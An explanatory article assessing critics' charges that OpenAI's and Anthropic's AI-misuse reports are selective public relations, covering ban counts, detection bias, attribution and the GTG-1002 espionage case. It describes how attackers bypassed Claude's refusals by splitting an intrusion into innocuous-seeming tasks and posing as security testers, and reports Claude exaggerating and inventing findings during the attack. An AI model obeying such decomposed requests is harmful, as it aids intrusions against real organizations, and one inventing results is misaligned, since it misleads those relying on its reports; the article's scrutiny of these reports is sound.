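# Criticism of AI companies' voluntary misuse reports as selective public relations

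## What do AI companies publish about misuse, and who decides what goes in?

In a misuse report, also called a threat report, an AI company describes cases of people using its models for harm and what it did about them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such reports since February 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, since March 2025. The cases include romance scams, malware, spying and influence operations (covert efforts to sway public opinion, usually through accounts that hide who runs them). No law specifies what the reports must contain, and some security researchers, journalists and academics regard them more as public relations than as evidence.

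### From a suspicious account to a published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a six-step procedure. Staff detect suspicious activity through automated tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators review the activity to learn what the user was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they identify who is behind it. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, and "when relevant" shares the findings with governments, other investigators and the public. OpenAI has a similar team of analysts, investigators and security engineers, which it introduced to the public in *Event Replay* (2025), the transcript of an online discussion.

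Outsiders can help a company detect misuse by sending tips, and their published research can help identify the culprit when it points to the same people as the company's evidence. The company alone decides what breaks its rules, which accounts to investigate, and whether, when and in how much detail to publish a case. It also holds the main evidence, which is the users' conversations with the model.

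That discretion affects when cases are published and which details are included. In September 2026 Anthropic published cases that it had disrupted as early as the previous December. It described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, but withheld the institutions, countries and biological agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic had clear reasons for caution, since the people involved were working scientists and it did not assert that they meant harm, but nobody outside the company can investigate those cases. In the same report, Anthropic named several Chinese AI companies that it accused of copying its models.

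Attribution is the judgment about who is behind an operation, such as a particular government. Investigators rarely start with a name, so they compare language, working hours, targets and tools with those of earlier operations to estimate who is probably responsible. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Korean and wanted help with malware and phishing emails. The activity fitted two East Asian time zones and overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. This was consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently make that attribution. It also found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious files in Trellix's report.

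OpenAI was more confident in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). The accounts "very likely" came from Russia, and they promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Anyone can inspect part of the evidence. An article on the institute's website refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which looks like a machine translator's failure to translate the Russian word for traffic light, and OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles had come from elsewhere on the internet. But the case against the ChatGPT users also rests on prompts that OpenAI holds, which were in Russian and told the model to hide any sign of it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not determine how the operators were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

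An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attack, such as a domain name or file fingerprint, that others can search for on their own networks. If a ministry's security staff find a listed domain in their logs, they learn that the ministry may be a victim, and the report gains some outside confirmation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a section of indicators with its account of a Russian espionage actor. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI wrote that it had shared indicators with partners, which helps those partners but not other readers.

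A defender can use a published indicator to confirm that an attacker controlled a certain server, but not to find out whether a chatbot wrote the code on that server or how much of the work the model did. AI companies can see the prompts but not what happens afterward. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said of a Russian-speaking malware developer that it could not independently verify any activity outside its own platform.

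### The two main series

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. By October 2025 the company had reported more than 40 networks of accounts. Its reports usually collected several cases, with ten in the June 2025 edition and seven in October's. During 2026 it turned to shorter reports on one or two operations each. A June report dealt with Chinese-linked accounts that criticized American data centers, and an August report dealt with the supposed Russian think tank. Another August report, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, was about a Cambodian fraud network. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covered Russian and Iranian operations.

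Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. It released collections in March and August 2025, then a November 2025 report on a single espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. Its next report, in September 2026, runs to more than 140 pages and covers seven kinds of harm. Cyber operations take up 37 of those pages, influence operations 40, and scams and fraud four. Page counts are a crude measure, since a fraud case may need less explanation than an intrusion. But Anthropic decided how much space to give each kind of harm, and it didn't report how many cases of each it had found.

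Few other developers do anything comparable. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared the leading companies' public reports of misuse, among other things. It credited OpenAI and Anthropic with regular reports and listed one for Google DeepMind, from January 2025. Meta published quarterly reports about its social platforms but none about its AI models. The institute found no misuse reports for xAI, and for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it listed only legal duties to report to the Chinese authorities. The comparison is a year old, and some of the entries may have changed since. It makes the criticism seem somewhat odd, because critics can only examine the reports of companies that publish them.

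### What the ban counts measure

Besides case studies, Anthropic publishes a ban count every six months on a web page called the Transparency Hub. The count is the total number of accounts it closed in that period, without case details. The earliest figure here is 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The count was 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2026). The last column below is calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

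| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The numbers do not measure the rate of misuse of Claude, so their almost eightfold rise between the last two periods does not show that misuse grew by that much.

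Many of the bans may have nothing to do with hacking or propaganda. In the 2026 versions of the page, Anthropic says that it acts on violations of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms of service, and its rules on which regions may use Claude. The total, which Anthropic does not break down by reason, could therefore include both a ransomware gang and a student in an unsupported country who asked for help with an essay. In August 2025 the page mentioned only the usage policy, so it is unclear whether the earlier and later figures count the same kinds of bans.

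The count measures accounts rather than people, so one organization can add thousands to it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of sending requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The page also gives no total number of accounts, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, to 11%. People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned, so this is not an error rate for all 11.4 million bans. But the increase suggests that either the banning or the handling of appeals had changed, and either change would also weaken the comparison with 2025.

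### Detection bias

A more general problem underlying these difficulties is detection bias, the distortion that arises because a company can report only the misuse it looks for and finds. The number it reports is roughly the true amount of misuse multiplied by the share it catches. If that share rose from 10% to 80% while misuse stayed the same, the reported number would grow eightfold. These percentages are invented, but nobody outside Anthropic has the real ones, and Anthropic can only estimate how much it misses.

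For a long time Anthropic searched for child abuse material by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. It later added classifiers, programs that try to recognize material nobody has catalogued. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases, and 2,018 of them came from the classifier for new material. Hash matching alone would probably have missed those, so the reported total would have been lower for the same amount of abuse.

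In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined for insurers whether AI incidents were growing faster than AI use. They included Anthropic's ban counts in their index of incidents but warned that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, that the criteria may change over time, and that such figures mix harm done with harm prevented. A high count may therefore be a sign of a diligent company. Critics who treat a large number as an admission of failure and companies that treat it as proof of vigilance are both inferring too much from it.

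Case studies have a less obvious form of the same bias. Much of what bad actors ask for looks harmless by itself, such as a translation, a bug fix, or a simple website. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behavior to detect it, which presumably makes it more likely to catch groups that investigators already know how to recognize. Investigators can also lose track of operators who switch models. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in the 2025 discussion that one influence operation stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed without OpenAI's models. Anthropic later caught it on Claude. "Where they've gone now, we don't have eyes on that," Nimmo said. An operator who switches to a downloadable model on a private computer no longer appears in either company's reports.

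One Anthropic publication offers something between a case study and a bare count. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk and found that the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. This is much more informative than a total, but the researchers selected the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify, and did not say how many cyber bans there were in all. (Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, for all reasons, in six of those months.) They also conceded that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), repeats the increase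 but omits that caveat.

So the public has a total that combines everything and a set of individual cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Companies publish little about what typical misuse looks like or how much of it there is.

### Four different charges

Critics tend to use "public relations" to cover several complaints. These are best considered separately, because one may apply to a report when the others do not, and each would require different evidence to settle.

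Anthropic's biology cases are *unverifiable*, meaning that outsiders cannot check them, though they may be accurate in every detail. Anthropic could fix this by publishing more indicators or by giving an independent reviewer access to the records.

A report is *overstated* if its claims go further than the company's own evidence. Readers can test for this by comparing the headline with the details and with what other investigators found. A summary that leaves out the caveat about detection is a small example.

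A report is *selective* if its published cases give a wrong picture of all the cases the company found. Anthropic has called its published cases atypical, which partly concedes that its reports are selective. Security researchers normally choose remarkable cases, and this does no harm as long as nobody treats them as representative. It would be worse if a company left out whole kinds of harm, but showing that would require knowing what it found and did not publish.

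A report is *self-serving* if the company's interests shaped which case it chose or how it described the case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is hard to classify by this definition. OpenAI needs data centers, and the report covers Chinese-linked accounts that attacked data centers and OpenAI itself. But OpenAI hardly exaggerated the accounts' success. It put the activity in the lowest category of a standard scale for the reach of influence operations, said that most of the posts got little or no engagement, and included screenshots of some of them.

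The charge of self-interest is easy to make and hard to refute. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers novel offensive capabilities, which is reassuring for a company that sells them. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed" the gap in labor and tools between state hackers and lone operators, which suits a company that presents itself as careful about dangerous technology. A critic could call both statements convenient, but whether either is true depends on the evidence in the individual cases.

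## What did security researchers doubt about Anthropic's espionage report, and were they right?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic released *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a 13-page report on GTG-1002, an alleged Chinese state group. Anthropic said that in mid-September it had caught the group using Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs, to attack roughly 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a "small number" of them.

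In the blog post, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people were needed at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. It also admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Some passwords Claude claimed to have stolen did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

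Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Some doubted that AI could do what Anthropic described, and those doubts now look mistaken. Others complained that Anthropic had given no evidence for this particular case. Their complaint looks much more justified, because outsiders can check little more of the case now than they could in November 2025.

### Could attackers get this much out of Claude?

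Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when "the rest of us have to deal with ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips."

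This objection partly misreads the 80–90% figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. By Anthropic's account, the attackers also had to deal with hallucinations. Anthropic said they got around Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests.

Security researchers were also getting results with AI, and CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gave two examples from earlier in 2025. An AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the leaderboards at companies that pay hackers for reporting flaws, and researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available version of ChatGPT.

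The evidence from outside Anthropic is now much stronger. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out an attack step by step. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such program, Artex. Google says China-linked hackers now use agents to automate large parts of their intrusions and can finish some campaigns in under six hours (Morris, *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*). On December 1 the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*,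 2026).

None of this proves that Anthropic described September 2025 accurately. Models improved a lot over the following year, so what was common in late 2026 might still have been out of reach when GTG-1002 supposedly did it. The wider rise also came later than Anthropic's readers might have expected. Anthropic told security teams in November 2025 to assume that "a fundamental change has occurred." Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that almost a year later, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of software flaws being found. But the XBOW and New York University results were already public in 2025, so there was never much reason to think the campaign was impossible.

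### What does "80 to 90%" measure?

Two academics questioned Anthropic's figure for how much of the campaign the AI carried out autonomously. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing software could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the overall account was probably overstated. Both spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

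Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, conceded part of this to CyberScoop. People had built the framework that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools, and Klein called this the hardest part of the system. After Claude listed what it found on a target's network, a person had to review the list before Claude went on to the next step. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," Klein said.

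In the full report, the 80–90% figure is a share of "tactical" work, which excludes building the framework and choosing the targets. The blog post applies the figure to "the campaign," which seems to include both. The post, which is the version most people read, therefore claims more than the report supports.

The report does give times for two examples. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting data, and a person spends five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time is between about 1% and 14%, which is roughly in line with Anthropic's claim or below it. But time is a poor measure of who did the work, because an ordinary vulnerability scanner can also run for hours after someone spends two minutes starting it.

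Anthropic said it based the figure on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation. It also argued that the tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model. Several requests per second is too fast for someone typing by hand, but that rate doesn't show how many of the decisions came from Claude and how many from the attackers' own software. In its original post, Anthropic gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second." A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second," which is perhaps several hundred times slower.

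Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI," Easterly wrote, as opposed to tasks that standard tools could have done. Easterly also asked how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up and how reliable its output was, and suggested that prompts, code samples and failures would help defenders learn. Anthropic had given a rough answer on human intervention and a few examples of invented results. It has offered only Klein's estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten people as a comparison with standard tools.

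A June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, against 16 for the median account, and received the maximum risk score of 100. But dozens of medium-risk actors had used about as many techniques. The researchers attributed the difference to GTG-1002's use of an AI agent to link the stages of an attack and make decisions as it went. ATT&CK has no category for that, so the study uses standard terms for everything except the feature that supposedly made this group exceptional. Anthropic also devised the risk score, and one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so a score of 100 mostly restates Anthropic's judgment.

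The study shows that GTG-1002 was an outlier even in Anthropic's data. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, while 560 used it to develop malware. Researchers who thought AI helped with separate tasks, mostly before a break-in, were describing the typical account fairly well.

### Familiar tools and few successes

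Ars Technica also argued that the attack wasn't very impressive. The hackers used open-source tools that defenders already knew how to detect, and they broke into only a few of their targets. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," said Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher. Many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that they thought had not made attackers much more capable.

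Anthropic itself had said that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools. Researchers disagreed about whether this mattered. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial, but that people who dismissed them for this reason were overlooking what mattered, that the AI largely ran the sequence itself. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, saw a benefit in speed and scale for attackers who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden.

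The argument based on the small number of successful attacks is weaker than it seems. Ars Technica gave no success rate for human hackers against similar targets, so it's hard to say whether a handful out of 30 is bad. A low rate also matters less when each attempt takes little human effort. In a hypothetical case, a team that breaches five of 30 organizations has done better than a team that breaches one of three, even though its success rate is lower.

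The NCSC has since agreed with the critics almost completely about the tools themselves. Martin reported its view that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI were new, that the activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of it. Attacks rose anyway, because the software is fast, exhaustive and cheap. Anthropic likewise said that none of its September 2026 cases depended on a technique defenders had never seen.

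Beaumont had predicted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that the operational impact "should likely be zero," since existing detection would probably work. This has held up reasonably well for organizations with good detection, but many don't have it. The Stack reported that the security researcher Daniel Card complained at the time that most organizations can't get their staff to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about. Card meant this as a reason to worry less about AI, but it is also a good reason to expect that cheap, persistent and unoriginal attacks will often succeed.

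### The missing indicators

Neither the report nor the blog post contained any indicators of compromise, which was the most common complaint. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," Beaumont wrote. A security specialist who goes by djnn pointed out that such reports normally also give details like phishing addresses and the names of the attackers' tools. Anthropic gave none of these, and djnn concluded that the paper "smells like bullshit." BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information and got no answer.

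In response, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," Klein said. The private sharing would have protected some potential victims, and it may have let someone outside Anthropic check part of the story. But Klein did not name any recipient who could vouch for it, or explain why the public should not have the same information.

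Beaumont suspected that Anthropic left out the indicators because it didn't want anyone to call it out. Anthropic may have had more innocent reasons, such as protecting the victims or an ongoing investigation, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. Other companies have published indicators, however. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity included them in a report on a group that it believed to be linked to China. Volexity inferred that the group was using a language model from its nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign, and acknowledged that such a judgment is difficult to make credibly. Anthropic could see the AI use directly but did not share evidence of the attack.

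Anthropic's practice has since changed. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups, and readers can compare its account of one of them, GTG-20006, with Microsoft's. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (July 2026) describes hackers who took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices and steal their accounts. Microsoft assessed that they were part of Midnight Blizzard, a group the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft also published its own indicators and said that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations.

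Anthropic also linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard and cited Microsoft's report for the hotel method. Both accounts describe fake software updates, tampering with internet traffic, the theft of Microsoft 365 accounts and malware with a "cloud sync" name. They are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. Microsoft also did not say which model the hackers used or how much of the work the model did. The evidence is still far better than anything available for GTG-1002, because Microsoft could see the attacks itself and other defenders can search for traces of them.

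The Russian case makes Anthropic's investigators look competent, which is a reason to trust their earlier work somewhat more. It also shows that Anthropic can publish indicators for a state espionage campaign when it chooses to. The September 2026 report has none for GTG-1002. Such indicators would now do little to stop attacks, but they could still help outsiders confirm that the campaign took place. They would not show whether AI carried out 80–90% of it, as Anthropic claimed.

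### Was it a Chinese state group?

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution but gave no reasons in either document. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said the report "makes bold, speculative claims but doesn't supply verifiable threat intelligence evidence," in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. One critic on social media gave the paper to Claude and asked whether it contained any proof that a Chinese state group was responsible. Claude answered that there was "no evidence whatsoever," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. A chatbot's opinion doesn't settle the question, but the 13-page paper does omit the reasons for the attribution.

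Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the evidence linking the attackers to the Chinese state. Their infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that could not be made public.

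These are normal grounds for an attribution, and they make it plausible. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest evidence and the part outsiders most need details about, but Klein did not say which servers or which earlier groups were involved. The working hours are weaker evidence because they could fit a private contractor as well as a government office. China's embassy in the US denied involvement, but it would presumably have done so whether or not the attribution was correct.

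Some observers found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected them to build something in-house and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later cases make their choice look less strange. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Chinese-speaking operators, including two university students, had used Claude for a long-running espionage operation. Other hackers now behave more as Saade expected. Morris reported that some install open-source models on cloud networks they have broken into, which hides their activity from companies that might be monitoring it.

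SC Media wrote that the security community usually looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies after a claim like Anthropic's. MITRE's catalogue now has an entry on the campaign, but it doesn't provide third-party validation. The entry lists 26 techniques and cites one source for all of them, with a second source only for the opening summary. The descriptions closely follow Anthropic's November 2025 report and include no victim's name, server address or finding by another investigator. The entry also lacks three techniques that Guru and colleagues later said GTG-1002 had used, which suggests that MITRE worked from the public report without access to fuller records.

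MITRE is also more cautious than Anthropic was, describing GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is vaguer than a state-sponsored group. In September 2026, Anthropic itself called the campaign the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group. This may only be looser phrasing, but "suspected" is the safer word for readers who cannot see the evidence.

### Was it marketing?

Card called the report "marketing guff," and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Jones (2025) argued more mildly, in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model advertised Anthropic's lead, and that the disclosure made the company look like the responsible one in a young industry. But Jones also pointed out that Anthropic publishes things that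 other companies often try to conceal.

Anthropic did have a product to sell. It used the report to argue that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense," and advised security teams to experiment with AI. Security companies have the same incentive to talk up AI attacks, as the BBC noted.

The commercial motive is a good explanation for the report's tone, with its claims of "unprecedented" autonomy and "multiple firsts," but it doesn't explain the whole case well. Some critics called the report "made up," according to BleepingComputer, but Anthropic said it had notified victims and the authorities, any of whom could have contradicted an invented story. The report also included unflattering admissions that hackers had fooled Claude by pretending to work in security, and that Anthropic had caught them only after they had broken into several organizations.

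## Do the reports dwell on foreign governments and leave out other harm?

The dispute over GTG-1002 was about whether Anthropic described one case accurately. A company could also mislead readers with accurate accounts, by publishing mainly cases in which the culprit was a rival government. Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, made roughly this complaint about OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

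The complaint is partly right. Three-quarters of the cases in three of OpenAI's reports came from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and none came mainly from the United States. But the reports contain more fraud than Bender suggested, and a count of published cases can't show whether OpenAI left out other cases or never found them.

### Bender's objections

In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, Bender responded to OpenAI's June 2025 misuse report and NPR's story about it, *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Bender pointed out that NPR's only sources were OpenAI's Ben Nimmo and the company's own reports. The post makes four objections, some easier to test with evidence than others.

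One possible explanation for the focus on foreign governments is that casting China as the enemy helps OpenAI lobby in Washington, where AI companies often argue that regulation would help China catch up. OpenAI's motive is hard to prove, but the reports themselves refer to its lobbying, which readers don't need to know about to understand a case about malware. The second paragraph of the June 2025 report cites OpenAI's submission to the White House on AI policy and promotes "democratic AI." The October 2025 report also cites the submission, and says democratic AI follows principles "America has always stood for."

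Bender also argued that the reports shift responsibility away from OpenAI, which built the tool and does not watermark its text. This is mostly a moral argument, so counting cases won't settle it. The reports include some details that embarrass the company. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but it still edited the same user's status reports about covert campaigns.

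The objection about surveillance is that the reports make it seem normal for an unaccountable company to monitor people's conversations without a warrant. The reports do show how much OpenAI's investigators can see. For example, the February 2026 report mentions users who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer." Opinion research could test whether such details make readers more accepting of surveillance, but Bender did not cite any.

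The remaining objection is that the reports play down other harm, such as fraud by Americans and chatbots that worsen mental health crises. This objection is the easiest to test because anyone can count the cases.

### What the count shows

The table covers all 24 cases in OpenAI's reports of June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. Each chapter about particular operators counts as one case, so the table omits a general introduction to romance scams. It gives OpenAI's best judgment of each case's origin, even where OpenAI wrote "likely" or, for North Korea, said only that the activity was consistent with known groups. Cases involving several harms are listed under the main purpose OpenAI described.

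| Origin | Influence operations | Hacking | Scams and job fraud | Spying and surveillance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Russia, or Russian-speaking | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| North Korea (suspected) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Iran | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 24 |

The first four rows add up to 18 cases, or 75%. Two of the October chapters combine several cases. One covers at least four scam operations, and the other covers five users apparently linked to the Chinese government. Counting all of these separately changes the share only slightly, to 22 of 31, or 71%.

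An actor from one of these countries does not necessarily work for its government. OpenAI identified the two malware developers in the second row mainly by their language, and it linked one of them to criminal groups. It thought a marketing company probably ran one of the Russian influence operations. It is therefore accurate to say that the reports dwell on countries the US government considers adversaries, but slightly exaggerated to say that they dwell on foreign governments.

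OpenAI may also be more likely to catch these operators than others. It blocks access from China and North Korea, so anyone using ChatGPT there is already breaking its rules. Tips from Meta, which has tracked some of these groups for years, led OpenAI to one of the Chinese operations and one of the Russian ones. An American consultant who used ChatGPT to write hundreds of fake comments in English would presumably stand out less. This detection bias could produce a table as lopsided as this one even if OpenAI published everything it found.

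Some cases don't fit Bender's description. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI named Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines that flooded social media with praise for President Ferdinand Marcos, whose country is an American ally. In May 2024, it had named STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel, as the operator of another influence operation. The two operations that OpenAI rated highest for reach in these three reports were not Chinese. One was Russian, and the other defended an alleged cult leader jailed in Argentina, apparently without any government's involvement. Both got articles onto real news sites.

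### Fraud and the harms that don't appear

Bender described the threats in the June 2025 report as propaganda by China, with Russia and Iran mentioned in passing. But only five of the report's ten cases were mainly influence operations. The others included a Cambodian scam that offered people more than $5 to like a TikTok video, then charged them to keep working.

Fraud still seems to get less attention than its frequency would suggest. In October 2025, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as scammers were using it to commit them. If the two figures count the same kind of use, scammers must have used ChatGPT at least hundreds of thousands of times a month. OpenAI didn't explain how it made this estimate, which reflects well on the company. The estimate suggests that fraud is a common kind of misuse, but only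 five of the 24 cases are about scams or job fraud. It doesn't mean that OpenAI has thousands of unpublished cases, because a few large scam centers could account for much of the activity.

OpenAI's February 2026 report devotes ten of its 35 pages to the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had a single ChatGPT account, and eight to romance scams and a fake service for recovering scam losses. OpenAI had good reason to write at length about that user, whose status reports described hundreds of staff harassing critics of the Chinese government around the world. According to the status reports, the staff spread a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found matching posts online. Many of the victims in the chapter are Chinese, which also makes the charge of Sinophobia less convincing.

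None of the 24 cases is about ChatGPT worsening a user's mental health. Misuse reports cover only people who set out to do harm, which is sensible for a team of investigators. But it means that someone other than OpenAI is to blame for every harm in the reports, so a person who read nothing else about ChatGPT would get too favorable an impression of the company.

Anthropic's choices are open to similar criticism. Its September 2026 report devotes four of its 154 pages to scams and fraud, compared with 30 to surveillance, 18 to conventional weapons and ten to biological misuse. Another 12 cover illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic was the main victim of this copying, and gave it three times as much space as fraud against the public.

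These shares understate Anthropic's attention to ordinary crime, because the long chapter on cyber operations also covers some of it. That chapter describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, including one who ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) also had a separate section on fraud and a chapter on North Koreans who got remote jobs under false identities.

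Anthropic has given two different accounts of how it chooses cases. In spring 2025 it called them "representative of broader patterns" and said it had picked them to illustrate emerging trends, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). In 2026 it admitted, more candidly, that the cases are atypical. Choosing for novelty would also explain why fraud gets so little space, since translating messages for romance scams is not new.

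OpenAI has said less about how it chooses cases. In October 2025 it described its examples as the kinds of activity that may cause "society-scale harms," and called its chapter on the Chinese government "a limited snapshot" based on a selection of bans. Neither company has published a rule precise enough for an outsider to predict which cases it will report.

### The data center campaign

OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* on June 10, 2026. This report best supports the charge of self-interest, because the Chinese accounts it describes were attacking something OpenAI badly needs.

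The operators of one group of accounts, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon," wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and posed online as Americans. OpenAI thought they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They used ChatGPT to create comments and comic strips about data centers raising families' electricity bills, then posted them on X, sometimes with links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #capacityauction, after the auctions in which a grid operator buys future generating capacity. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but OpenAI's models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

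OpenAI openly said that the data center campaign achieved little, finding "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. It gave its lowest rating for reach in the part of the report about a second campaign, against American tariffs, and didn't rate the data center campaign separately. It also didn't say how many accounts or posts were involved, so readers can't tell how big the data center campaign was.

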